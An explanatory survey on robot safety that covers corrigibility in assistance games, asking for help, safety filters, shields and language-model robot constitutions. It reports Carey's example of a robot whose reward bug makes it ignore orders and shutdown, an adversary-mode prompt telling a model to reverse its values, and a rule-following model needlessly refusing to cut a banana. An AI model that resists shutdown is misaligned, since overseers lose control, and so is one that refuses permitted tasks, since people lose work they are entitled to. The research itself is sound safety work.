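The case for deferring depends on the robot's probabilities being roughly right. Suppose the robot puts the probability that the woman wants milk at 0.99, when it is really 0.6, and she makes mistakes 5% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.8 points and waiting 9.4, so it pours. At the true probability, acting is worth 2 points and waiting 5.5.

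*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can cause the same failure. In its example, an action is worth 2 points in half of cases and −50 in the other half, while a safe alternative is always worth 1. The robot's code has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that turns the −50 into +54. A robot with the error always calculates that the risky action is better, so neither an order nor a shutdown command changes what it does. The error coincides with the harmful outcome in 5% of cases, which lowers the average by 2.5 points, more than the person can gain from all the other cases.

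If engineers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown command, the person can order the safe alternative and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9 points. This fails if the robot can take a route on which nobody can give the command. A large reward for shutting down does not help, because a working robot would then shut down too. Carey argues that shutdown should depend on one small, verified module instead of the whole reward function and prior. A separate safety controller can provide this for a robot arm, because the controller does not rely on the arm's estimate of what people want.

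*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers orders in general and proves that if people sometimes give bad orders, a robot with correct models can do better than one that always obeys. If the robot's model leaves out a feature people care about, it obeys less than it should, while irrelevant extra features make it obey more.

If speed is the only feature a robot uses to model what people want, and its reward is proportional to speed, then faster is either always better or always worse. No weight makes a medium speed the best choice, so if someone asks for one, the robot goes as fast or as slowly as it can. Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect missing features. A robot that uses maximum-likelihood estimation, which picks the preferences that best explain the orders so far, should obey almost any first order. If it would disobey, it probably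 lacks a feature and should follow orders for now. This default is sensible only for orders within the robot's fixed limits on injury.

### Too many goals, and more than one person

Assistance games are also hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in their original paper that the two-player game can be reduced to a problem with one decision-maker. This makes the calculation exponentially easier, but the robot still has to plan for everything it might learn. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) said the games had been intractable until then and offered a faster method. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still consider exact solutions generally too slow for a robot to compute as it works. But they identify a class of games, including their block-building example, in which one action reveals the goal and the exact solution is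 quick to compute.

An approximate solution may be good enough. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than $10^{400}$ designs. A neural network predicts the plan and the player's next actions, and a search program uses these predictions to choose the assistant's moves. Players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When a player removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant removed others like them.

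The researchers also compared models of the player. Models that assumed nearly perfect play predicted people's actions badly. The researchers chose one that combined planning with recordings of five people. A robot in a kitchen would need a similarly realistic model of the people there, and its mistakes would be harder to undo than a misplaced block.

The game also has only one person, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave groups with competing objectives to future work. When the cook and the woman want incompatible things, the robot cannot serve a single $\theta$ until someone decides how much each person's wishes count, and observing the two of them for longer will not settle that. For stopping, designers can avoid the problem by letting anyone in the room halt the robot, though some halts will be unnecessary, such as when a toddler presses the button.

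### Asking when several options are plausible

Engineers can build a robot that asks for help without solving an assistance game. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced a method called KnowNo for robots that use a language model to plan. The model proposes four possible next steps, KnowNo adds "an option not listed here", and the model rates each one with a probability. Because language models can be confidently wrong, KnowNo calibrates the ratings by conformal prediction, which Thumm and colleagues also used to predict where people's joints would be. With 99 example tasks and a target of 90%, it works like this:

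1. For each example, subtract the model's rating of the correct option from 1. The result is high when the model rated the correct option poorly.
2. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest, since $(99+1)\times0.9=90$. Suppose it is 0.8.
3. On a new task, keep every option with a rating of at least $1-0.8=0.2$.
4. If exactly one option remains, carry it out. Otherwise, ask.

If someone says "bring her a mug" and the model rates the blue mug 0.5, the red mug 0.3 and everything else below 0.2, the robot asks which mug to bring. If the model rates the blue mug 0.85, the robot fetches it. When a new task comes from the same source as the examples, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the correct option stays on the list at least 90% of the time. Poor ratings make the robot ask more often, but they don't lower that percentage below 90%.

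In 2023, Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a mobile robot in an office kitchen. They gave the robot ambiguous instructions, such as to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there were two bowls and one was metal. They compared KnowNo with a simpler method that adds options until their ratings reach a set total.

| Method | Asked for help | Chose a correct plan | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
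| KnowNo | 67% | 87% | 76% |
| Simpler method | 81% | 87% | 75% |
| Never asking | 0% | 62% | 51% |

These figures reflect the language models of the time. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards particular answer letters, KnowNo still reached its target for correct plans, but only by asking for help 86% of the time.

The guarantee assumes that the person answers correctly, that the robot has identified the objects and that it can carry out the plan. The gap between 87% and 76% shows how much the last assumption can matter. The target also gives every mistake the same weight, although putting a metal bowl in the microwave could start a fire and picking the wrong mug is trivial.

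Later work has tried to make robots ask fewer or better questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model itself to leave fewer options on the list. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (2026) criticises KnowNo for assuming correct answers and looks for questions that are informative and easy to answer. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot learning to move a mug tells the person which part of the task it has not understood, so the person can demonstrate only that part. *AmbiK* (2025) provides a set of ambiguous kitchen tasks for comparing such methods, and the safety benchmark ASIMOV-Agentic also tests requests for human help.

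Conformal prediction does not remove every error. In *Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2025), a system received 60 ambiguous requests. It flagged 16 as uncertain, resolved 35 and failed on 9, about a fifth of the requests it did not flag.

The method is also a poor fit for vision-language-action models, which produce a long sequence of movements instead of choosing from a short list. *INSIGHT* (2025) trains a second network to recognise, from patterns of uncertainty in such a model's output, when the robot should ask for help, and uses conformal prediction mainly as a diagnostic baseline. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) likewise reports that a learned estimate of uncertainty works better than one taken directly from the model's action probabilities.

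### What a question costs

Every question takes some of a person's attention. In the milk example, an error-free answer is worth 4 points more than acting at once, so the robot should ask only if the interruption reduces the benefit to the woman by less than that. If the robot is already 90% sure, the answer is worth only 1 point more than acting at once.

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) had 20 people each supervise a four-legged Spot robot exploring an outdoor site while also checking the labels it gave to objects. To compare ways of asking for help, they ran three ten-minute sessions in which the robot either never asked, asked whenever its movement or progress fell below a fixed threshold, or decided when to ask using a policy learned from simulated missions.

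| | Never asked | Fixed thresholds | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Workload (out of 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

During training, the policy's network also learned to predict how well the robot would do alone and how much a person's help would achieve. The robot asked for help most often when the first prediction was low and the second was high. These two conditions roughly match the ones for deferring in the off-switch game, which are the robot's uncertainty and the person's reliability.

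Workload was highest when the robot never asked questions, probably because people had to keep watching for trouble themselves. A few well-chosen questions can therefore save effort overall. Trust did not differ significantly between the three versions. The participants were mostly novices, and answering the robot was part of their job. The learned policy asked one question a minute, which may be far more than a cook making dinner would tolerate.

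The timing of a robot's questions matters as well as their number. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which people working at a computer were slower, made more errors, and felt more discomfort and anxiety when they were interrupted in the middle of a task instead of at a natural break. However, *EgoAsk* (2026), which compares questions asked during and after household tasks, points out that people may find it easier to answer while they are still handling the object concerned. A question about where a pan belongs could wait until the cook has drained the pasta but is still holding the pan. If the robot is unsure whether it can safely carry hot tea past him, it has to stop first and ask when he is free.

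## Keeping a learned policy within safety limits

A robot can ask for help only if it detects that it needs it, but a learned policy can be confidently wrong. A robot that has run a hundred errands past people who stood still may carry the tea at full speed behind a cook who is about to step back. Engineers therefore want limits that hold even when the policy makes a mistake. They can train the policy to respect the limits, check its actions while the robot works, or do both.

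### Why a good average is not enough

Reinforcement learning maximises average reward, and a policy can have a high average even if it occasionally causes serious harm. Suppose one policy delivers the mug in 999 errands out of 1,000 and hits the cook in the other. If a delivery earns 1 point and a collision loses 10, this policy averages 0.989 points per errand. A slower policy never hits anyone but earns only 0.98 points per errand because its deliveries are late, so training favours the first policy.

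The engineer can raise the penalty, and above 19 points the slower policy scores higher. But nobody knows the collision rate in advance, so the engineer has to guess the right penalty, and if it is far too high, the robot may learn to stay on its charger. In *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) call such penalties "brittle, difficult to tune" and warn that they can leave a robot either too cautious or still unsafe. The collision may also never happen in training. Over 500 practice errands, the first policy has a 61% chance of hitting nobody, in which case even a huge penalty doesn't affect what the robot learns.

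### Limiting the average harm

Constrained reinforcement learning takes harm out of the reward and gives it a budget. The robot receives a separate cost $c_t$ for unsafe events, and training looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\right]\le d,$$

where $J$ is the expected reward, as before, and $d$ is the budget. A common method maximises $J-\lambda J_C$ and adjusts the price of harm, $\lambda$, during training. While the policy exceeds its budget, $\lambda$ rises, and when the policy is under budget, $\lambda$ falls. The engineer therefore chooses how much harm to allow, and the software finds the price. Developers usually run this training in simulation, although *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a learned world model instead.

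*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied constrained learning to a vision-language-action model. The robot fetched objects in simulated homes and incurred a cost for each unsafe event around hazards such as fragile objects and dangerous equipment. Compared with the best previous method, SafeVLA reduced the total cost by 83.58% and had a 3.85% higher success rate, so safety training need not make a robot worse at its job. It didn't eliminate unsafe events, however, and the hazards were only objects and rooms, so the figures don't measure how safely the robot would behave around people.

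A limit on the average does not limit what happens in any one run. Suppose $d$ allows an average of one collision per 100 errands, ignoring the discount. The policy can stay within this limit by colliding once in every hundredth errand, or ten times in one errand out of every 1,000. It can also hit the same person once whenever that person is present, if that is only 1% of errands. So a policy that has never learned to avoid someone with a walking frame could stay within the limit.

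*VLSA* (2025) objects that this kind of training treats safety as a soft objective and leaves nothing to enforce a boundary once the robot is working. Its alternative is a safety filter, which checks each action the policy proposes and changes it if necessary.

### Barrier functions

Many filters use a control barrier function, $h(x)$, which is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter requires

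$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\kappa h.$$

When $h$ is large, the robot may let it fall quickly. As $h$ approaches zero, the robot has to slow down, and at zero $h$ may not fall any further. The gain $\kappa$ sets how early the slowing starts. Among the actions that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's proposal. The handover rule that capped the gripper's speed at half its distance from the woman is a barrier condition with a gain of 0.5 per second and no margin.

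Suppose the robot has to keep 0.5 metres from the cook, who is 1.1 metres away, and the gain is 1 per second. Then $h$ is $1.1-0.5=0.6$ metres. If the robot approaches at speed $v_r$ and the cook approaches at $v_h$, the gap shrinks at the sum of the two speeds, so the condition becomes

$$v_r+v_h\le0.6\text{ m/s}.$$

The permitted speed depends heavily on what the engineer assumes about the cook:

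| Assumed speed of the cook towards the robot | Robot's permitted speed at 1.1 m | Distance inside which the robot must retreat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | approach at up to 0.6 m/s | 0.5 m |
| 0.5 m/s | approach at up to 0.1 m/s | 1.0 m |
| 1.6 m/s | retreat at 1.0 m/s or more | 2.1 m |

Under the worst-case assumption, the robot backs away from a cook who is standing still, and it can never come within 2.1 metres of anyone to hand over a mug. If the engineer assumes the cook will stand still, the robot can work near him. But if he then steps back at 1.6 metres a second, he uses up the 0.6-metre margin in less than 0.4 seconds, even if the robot stops at once. A forecast of his movement allows a compromise between these two assumptions, but the safety guarantee is then only as reliable as the forecast.

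The filter changes the policy's proposed motion as little as possible. If the policy proposes moving at 0.8 metres a second towards a stationary cook and 0.6 sideways, the filter cuts the speed towards the cook to 0.6 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes barrier functions as fast to compute and minimally invasive, and counts VLSA's collision layer among the filters other researchers have added to vision-language-action models.

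The mathematical guarantee also requires the robot to always have a permitted action available. A robot with a fridge behind it cannot retreat at a metre a second. The robot's motors limit how quickly it can brake. With a gain of 3 per second, the condition would allow the robot to approach a stationary cook at 1.8 metres a second from 1.1 metres away. To keep satisfying the condition, it would immediately have to brake at 5.4 metres per second squared, but the arm in the earlier stopping-distance example can brake at only 3.33. An engineer therefore has to choose a barrier whose condition the robot can physically satisfy.

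### A humanoid that practised with a barrier

Wang and colleagues use the barrier condition in training instead of in a filter. Their policy turns laser scans and measurements of the robot's own motion into motor commands for a Unitree G1 humanoid. Training in simulation penalises the policy if a simple linear model predicts that its action will break the barrier condition. It also penalises the policy whenever any obstacle is within 0.8 metres. The policy receives separate rewards for staying about 1.2 metres from people, approaching obstacles slowly and curving round them.

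The budget for coming within 0.8 metres is zero. Because costs are never negative, an expected cost of exactly zero would rule out violations in essentially every run. Training can't guarantee this, because it enforces the budget with weighted penalties and estimates the average cost from a finite number of runs. If the robot completed 3,000 independent simulated errands without a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. That bound would apply only to errands like the simulated ones.

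Wang and colleagues define a safe policy as one that stays safe with probability one from every safe starting state. Their training aims for this but doesn't prove that the policy achieves it, and no barrier filter checks the finished policy's actions. Their demonstrations on the physical robot around stationary and moving obstacles are evidence that the policy can avoid them, but finding out whether the robot's motion is comfortable requires asking people who share a room with it. Taken literally, the 0.8-metre rule would keep the robot out of any gap narrower than 1.6 metres, including most doorways.

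### Could the robot still avoid harm?

An engineer has to find a suitable barrier function, and for a complicated robot this can be hard. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, named after the equation that describes the problem in continuous time, computes one from a model of the motion. Let $\ell(x)$ be the present safety margin, which is the distance to the cook minus 0.5 metres in the example. The method calculates

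$$V(x)=\min\Big\{\ell(x),\ \max_u\min_w V\big(f(x,u,w)\big)\Big\},$$

where $u$ is the robot's action, $w$ is the cook's movement and $f$ predicts the next state. $V$ is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the robot does its best and the cook does his worst. The filter lets the policy act as long as $V$ will still be zero or more afterwards. Otherwise it substitutes the action that keeps $V$ highest.

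This condition is less restrictive than a typical hand-written barrier. Suppose the cook stands still, and the robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 3.33 metres per second squared. From 1.1 metres away, the robot can approach at about 1.7 metres per second and still stop half a metre from him, so the filter allows that speed. The barrier allowed only 0.6 metres per second. However, the cook may feel unsafe when the robot drives at him quickly and brakes at the last moment. If the filter only prevents collisions, the policy has to account for how safe he feels.

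Calculating $V$ exactly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. With 50 grid points per variable, three variables require 125,000 points and six require more than 15 billion. A robot arm has more than six variables when joint speeds are included, so researchers train neural networks to approximate $V$.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) learns such an approximation from camera images and uses it while training a vision-language-action model. The policy learns to earn reward in states the network classifies as safe and to recover near unsafe ones, so it doesn't constantly trade reward against safety. A vision-language model supplies the safety scores, so people don't have to label every step. Compared with SafeVLA, the method reduced safety costs by 57% on average across five benchmarks and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points. The new training objective evidently helps, but the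 policy still incurs 43% of the cost, so it has no strict safety guarantee.

Another problem with the worst-case calculation is that no state is safe if the cook can move faster than the robot. If he can walk at 1.6 metres a second and the robot can move at only 1.0, he would always catch it by chasing it. Starting 6.5 metres away, he would be within half a metre in ten seconds. $V$ is therefore negative everywhere, and the engineer has to either make a milder assumption about how the cook moves or guarantee something weaker than a permanent half-metre gap.

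### Checking that the robot can stop first

Jakob Thumm and Matthias Althoff (2022) make a smaller promise in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*. Their robot may be close to a person, but it must have stopped completely before the person can reach it. A shield, which is a filter that blocks actions it cannot verify, enforces this at every step:

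1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The shield adds a manoeuvre that brings the arm to a halt after that action.
3. It computes the space the arm could occupy until it halts, and the person's reachable set over the same time.
4. If the two never overlap, the robot carries out the action.
5. If they could overlap, the robot carries out the stopping manoeuvre that the shield verified one step earlier.

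The condition is that

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{robot}}(t)\cap\mathcal{R}_{\text{person}}(t)=\emptyset$$

at every moment $t$ until the arm has stopped. The robot starts at rest and never begins an action without a verified way to stop, so it always has one available. The proof does not depend on how the policy chooses its actions. A badly trained policy will make the robot stop often, but it cannot make the robot hit someone while moving, as long as the brakes work as modelled and the usual assumptions behind reachable sets hold.

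Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation with recordings of human movement. It protected the simulated people both during and after training, and the policy learned better because collisions no longer cut its practice runs short.

The promises differ most clearly when the robot faces the same cook at the same distance. For the shield, the table uses the reaction time, braking and margins from the earlier protective-distance example:

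| Condition with the cook 1.1 m away | Robot's permitted speed |
|---|---|
| Barrier, cook stands still | approach at up to 0.6 m/s |
| Barrier, cook may approach at 1.6 m/s | retreat at 1.0 m/s or more |
| Reachability, cook stands still | approach at up to 1.7 m/s |
| Shield, cook may approach at 1.6 m/s | approach at up to about 1.0 m/s |

The barrier and the shield are based on the same assumption about how fast the cook can walk, yet the barrier makes the robot back away at the same speed that the shield lets it move forward. This is because the barrier is meant to keep half a metre of space whatever he does, while the shield allows him to walk into the arm once it is stationary. The shield is more practical for most kitchen errands, but the arm must be gentle and blunt because he can still hurt himself on it. The robot must also be able to stop quickly, which is harder for a humanoid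 in mid-stride.

Engineers have put similar checks on policies that produce several actions at a time. *Zero-Shot Reactive Obstacle Avoidance for Generative Robot Policies* (2026) describes one called RAIL, which checks each sequence of actions for collisions and replaces any unsafe sequence with a safe backup computed beforehand.

### Steering the policy before it acts

A filter that only blocks actions can leave the robot stuck. For example, if the policy generates a reach that would pass through the cook's elbow, the filter stops it, and the policy generates the same reach again because the scene has barely changed. Inference-time guidance is meant to produce a better action without retraining the policy. It suits diffusion and flow-matching policies, which start with random numbers and refine them over several steps into a sequence of movements. At each step, the guidance software shifts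 the unfinished sequence away from obstacles.

*Coupled Guidance for Flow Matching* (2026) shows both the need for guidance and its limits. In simulation, a robot arm picked up a cube and moved it to a target in 99.8% of trials. When the researchers put an obstacle in the way, success fell to about 21%. Simple guidance raised it to 36%, and the best setting of their own method raised it to 81%. The arm's success on the original task therefore did not predict how it would perform with an obstacle in its path.

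Guidance can be fast enough for a moving scene. *Zero-Shot Reactive Obstacle Avoidance for Generative Robot Policies* introduces NUDGE, which builds a map of distances from live 3D measurements and adds only 2.5 milliseconds per sequence of actions. NUDGE protects the whole arm, but some other methods protect only the gripper. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) calculates the smallest correction that keeps the gripper clear of known obstacles. *Horizon-Coupled Obstacle Guidance for Relative-Action Diffusion Policies* (2026) spreads its corrections over the whole sequence but protects only a point on the gripper. With either method, the robot's elbow could still hit the cook even if its gripper avoided him.

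Google DeepMind uses inference-time guidance in Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026) presents as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. In DeepMind's own evaluation, safe task completion improved by 33% around obstacles and by 43% near people (Blanco, 2026). The improvement near people is especially welcome because so many of these methods have been developed using boxes and cubes. However, these figures don't show how often the robot still fails. If the 43% is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 20% to 29% of tasks or from 60% to 86%. Blanco also notes that the reported results omit the models' response times, which affect how much distance the robot must keep from people.

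Google DeepMind has a separate stopping function. According to Parada, the reasoning model ER 2 detects people nearby and triggers a safe stop. However, Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping when people enter the work area as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A developer who puts such a model in a kitchen still needs a conventional safety controller underneath it.

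### Hazards without a distance

Stopping in time can itself cause harm. If the robot brakes at 3.33 metres per second squared, the surface of the tea tilts by about 19 degrees. In a mug 8 centimetres across, the tea rises about 1.4 centimetres at the front edge, or more if it sloshes, so a full mug will spill. An engineer could write a limit on acceleration for a mug whose fill level the robot knows. Writing one for an open bag of rice or a stack of plates is much harder, because the danger depends on shapes and weights that the robot cannot measure directly.

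Andrea Bajcsy and Jaime Fisac (2024) argue in *Human–AI Safety* that control theory and generative AI can each supply what the other lacks. Developers mostly train generative models to produce outputs that people approve of, but judging outputs one at a time can miss harm, which often depends on how a person responds and what happens next. Control engineers calculate where a sequence of actions and responses may lead, but they usually need a hand-written model and a precise definition of failure. Bajcsy and Fisac propose using learned models to represent the situation and people's likely responses, then applying safety analysis to the whole interaction.

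In the kitchen, the woman might take the mug calmly, or she might touch its hot side and let go. A model that rates only the robot's movement would treat the two handovers alike. The analysis Bajcsy and Fisac propose would include her reaction and make the robot turn the handle towards her before she reached for it. Deciding which reactions to include is hard. Preparing for everything she could physically do gives a strong safety guarantee, but the robot may never let go of the mug. If it prepares only for the reactions a learned model predicts are likely, it can miss a dangerous one.

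Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) put part of this idea into practice in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. Their latent safety filter begins with a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, $z$, and predicts how $z$ will change after each action. A classifier learns from labelled examples which values of $z$ represent a failure, such as a spill. Software then approximates the reachability value $V$ over these compressed states. The robot carries out the policy's action only if

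$$V(\hat z_{\text{next}})\ge\delta,$$

where $\hat z_{\text{next}}$ is the predicted next state and $\delta$ is a safety threshold. If the value is too low, the filter switches to the action it expects to be safest.

A useful value function falls as soon as the robot starts to lift a bag of rice by the wrong corner. A detector trained to recognise a spill would stop the robot only once rice was falling out, when stopping does not help. Nakamura and colleagues used the filter to keep a real robot arm from spilling a bag's contents and from toppling cluttered objects. It worked with learned policies and with a person steering the arm remotely, which supports the case for keeping the filter separate from the policy.

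### Which guarantees survive learning?

If only the policy is learned, a shield's guarantee still holds, because the shield checks every action with its own model. The guarantee is weaker if the person detector is learned, because the shield cannot protect someone the detector misses. The overall risk therefore includes the detector's miss rate. Engineers can measure that rate, but the result is a statistic about the tested conditions, not a proof.

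When a robot relies on a learned model of motion, reachability analysis can prove that the predicted future is safe, but real objects, such as a cup of tea, may behave differently. If engineers know that a predicted position is never wrong by more than 5 centimetres, they can widen a 0.5-metre safety margin to 0.55 metres and keep the proof. Nobody has a comparable limit on the errors of a network that predicts images of kitchens.

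The failure classifier may matter most, since a latent filter can only avoid failures that its classifier detects. If the classifier misses 20 of 1,000 test spills, the filter will treat situations like those 20 as safe, even with a perfect world model. Conformal prediction can adjust the threshold so that the classifier catches a chosen share of failures similar to the test examples. But the filter then steers the robot away from those familiar failures, so the ones that still happen are likely to be different. Developers therefore need to repeat the test with the filter running. The approximation of $V$ can also be wrong, even if the world model and classifier are right.

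Exact models also have limits, particularly during a handover. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* that contact changes the equations of motion abruptly, so a single barrier function often stops being valid when the robot touches something. Once the woman grips the mug, the mug's movement depends on her hand as well as the gripper, and force matters as much as position. The robot may need one certificate for carrying the mug and another for letting go.

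It makes sense to give each hazard the strongest protection available. A conventional shield can prevent the arm from striking the cook, because engineers can measure distances and stopping times. A latent filter can then reduce spills, as long as it cannot overrule the shield, and a lid on the mug can keep hot tea from splashing someone when the robot stops suddenly. The latent filter's definition of failure depends on the examples people labelled. If they labelled only spills, it will not stop the robot from handing a toddler a full mug of hot tea without spilling it.

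## Giving robots safety rules in ordinary language

"Never hand a hot drink to a small child" is easy to say but hard to write as a limit on motion, because the robot may move the same way whether it keeps or breaks the rule. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, use the term semantic safety for common-sense constraints of this kind, which are too numerous to list. For example, a robot should not put a soft toy on a hot stove, serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy or point a knife at a person.

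### What distances and forces leave out

Suppose two guests are at the kitchen table and one of them is allergic to peanuts. A robot gently sets a bowl of peanuts in front of the other guest without touching anyone. A classical planner checks this delivery with constraints of the form $g(x,u)\le0$, where $x$ is the state and $u$ is the command. If $x$ contains only positions and speeds, swapping the guests' seats changes neither $x$ nor $g$, but the same delivery would now put the peanuts in front of the allergic guest, who could die.

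An engineer could add one variable for the allergy and another for what is in the bowl, but the toy on the stove would need two more, and other hazards would keep adding to the list. For the knife, an engineer can simply limit the angle between the blade and the nearest person. But the robot still has to recognise that it is holding a knife, identify the blade, and do the same for scissors, skewers and broken glass.

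Rules written in ordinary language don't need a list of variables, but until recently no robot could use them. Sermanet and colleagues recall that when roboticists were asked in 2009 about programming Asimov's laws, they objected that the laws "are in English". That objection no longer holds, because large language models accept rules in English as input.

### From hand-written rules to generated ones

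A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that developers put in the prompt of the model directing the robot. In AutoRT, a Google DeepMind system from 2024, a language model proposed tasks for robots in office buildings, then checked them against hand-written rules about safety and the robot's physical abilities. The rules excluded tasks that involved people, animals or sharp objects. This restriction was sensible for robots collecting training data, but it would also stop a robot from handing someone a mug.

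Sermanet and colleagues, who also work at Google DeepMind, argue that people writing rules by hand will miss rare situations. They have AI models write the rules instead:

1. Take an ordinary picture of a home or office from a video recorded by a robot or by a person wearing a camera.
2. Ask a vision-language model for a change that would make the scene dangerous, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and have an image generator make the change.
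3. Ask the model to imagine several contexts for the new picture, write good, bad and neutral instructions for each, and write rules that would prevent the bad ones.
4. Go through the rules one at a time, keeping a rule only if the constitution does not already cover it and it does not conflict with the others.
5. For each rule, ask a language model to invent a situation that breaks it and then to write an amendment that deals with that situation. Repeat this several times.

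The contexts matter because the same instruction can be right in one and wrong in another. A demolition robot may have good reason to pick up a chainsaw and cut the leg off a table, but a robot butler clearing the dishes does not. The amendments add exceptions to the rules. Asimov's First Law, taken literally, would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, because surgery injures the patient. The amended version requires the robot to minimise harm.

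To check an instruction, the software sends it to the model with the constitution, a picture and the context, and prompts the model to judge whether the instruction violates the constitution. In one test, the context was a robot chef and the instruction was to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, flagged a violation of the rule about fire and electrical hazards and suggested turning off the stove first.

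### What 84.3% alignment means

Sermanet and colleagues tested their constitutions on the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of questions they built from the altered pictures, injury reports from American hospitals, and ethical dilemmas. They used the injury reports only for questions; all the rules in their robot constitutions came from pictures. During the test, the model answers questions but no robot moves. "Alignment" is the percentage of instructions for which the model's yes-or-no answer matches people's judgement of whether the instruction is undesirable. Guessing would score about 50%.

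The headline figures average two versions of the test. In normal mode, the model simply answers. In adversary mode, it answers under a prompt to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to follow its constitution strictly.

| Constitution | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
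| The same 32 rules after five rounds of amendment | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules after ten rounds of amendment | 87.7% | 80.9% | **84.3%** |

The best constitution added only about 4 percentage points in normal mode. Most of the gain in the average came from adversary mode, where the model was told to reverse its values and the comparison is uneven. Without a constitution, the model had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable, so a low score mainly shows that it did as it was told. With a constitution, it had to judge whether the instruction broke a written rule, which depends much less on its values.

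Amendment clearly helped the 32 generated rules, which had at first done worse in normal mode than no rules at all, but it also made them 11 times as long. Ten rounds of amendment lowered the average for Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%. The 128 amended rules run to about 298,000 characters, which slows the model down and is far more than a family would read. A set of 32 rules based on science fiction scored 82.3% with about 12,500 characters.

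These percentages rest on limited evidence. The test questions contain 2,273 instructions, but Sermanet and colleagues list only 1,140 human labels for them, and none for the 2.9 million instructions in the training data. With 1,140 labels, chance could move a single score by about 2 points either way. The researchers also compared 339 constitutions on these questions, so luck probably explains part of the winner's lead.

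The human labels also leave out the instructions that depend most on the image. Sermanet and colleagues found that a model could often judge the automatically generated instructions without the image. They therefore made a second set by hand, with instructions such as "place finger under this", where the answer depends entirely on what the picture shows. None of the 159 instructions in that set has a human label.

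Even at the best score, about one judgement in eight is wrong, although everyday requests should be easier than deliberately difficult test questions. The score also counts a missed danger and a needless refusal as equal errors. In a live video demonstration, the model correctly allowed someone to cut a banana and refused to let them use the knife on a hand. On another occasion it refused to let them cut the banana because a rule protected fragile items. A robot that made many needless refusals would be safe but useless in a kitchen, and its owner might switch the rules off.

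### Recognising a danger and respecting a limit

In September 2025 the same group released a harder test, ASIMOV-2.0, which Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, describe. It has three parts:

| Material | Example of what the model has to do |
|---|---|
| 319 written scenarios based on hospital injury reports | Name the most likely injury and say how a proposed action would change the risk |
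| 287 generated videos, 5 to 10 seconds long | Say whether someone could be hurt and when it would be too late to step in |
| 164 generated images, each paired with a physical limit | Point only to objects that the robot can handle within that limit |

For example, a robot might be allowed to carry up to 10 kilograms with each arm, required to use both arms for heavier objects, and forbidden to lift anything over 20 kilograms. The model must then estimate each object's weight from a picture. It fails if any point it marks falls on a forbidden object.

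The leading models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, correctly named the likely injury in the written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging actions. The best score was 74% for predicting how an action would affect the risk and 66% for predicting how severe the injury could be afterwards. On the images, the models tested broke the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

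Some of this gap comes from the design of the test. Guessing would score 25% on naming an injury, because there are only four answers to choose from, while pointing allows many chances to make a mistake. But the mistakes also suggest a real weakness, because the models did worst on limits that depended on the shape and type of the gripper. When asked where to grasp an object so that it wouldn't rotate out of a simple clamp, all three leading models gave unsafe answers. A model can learn from text that knives cut people, but text contains little about how a particular gripper holds a knife.

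Video was harder than text, with GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks falling by 40 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.1's by 27. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment to step in was wrong by about 0.75 seconds on average, long enough for a cook walking at 1.6 metres a second to cover 1.2 metres. Smaller models, which are the most likely to be fast enough to run on a robot, generally scored lower.

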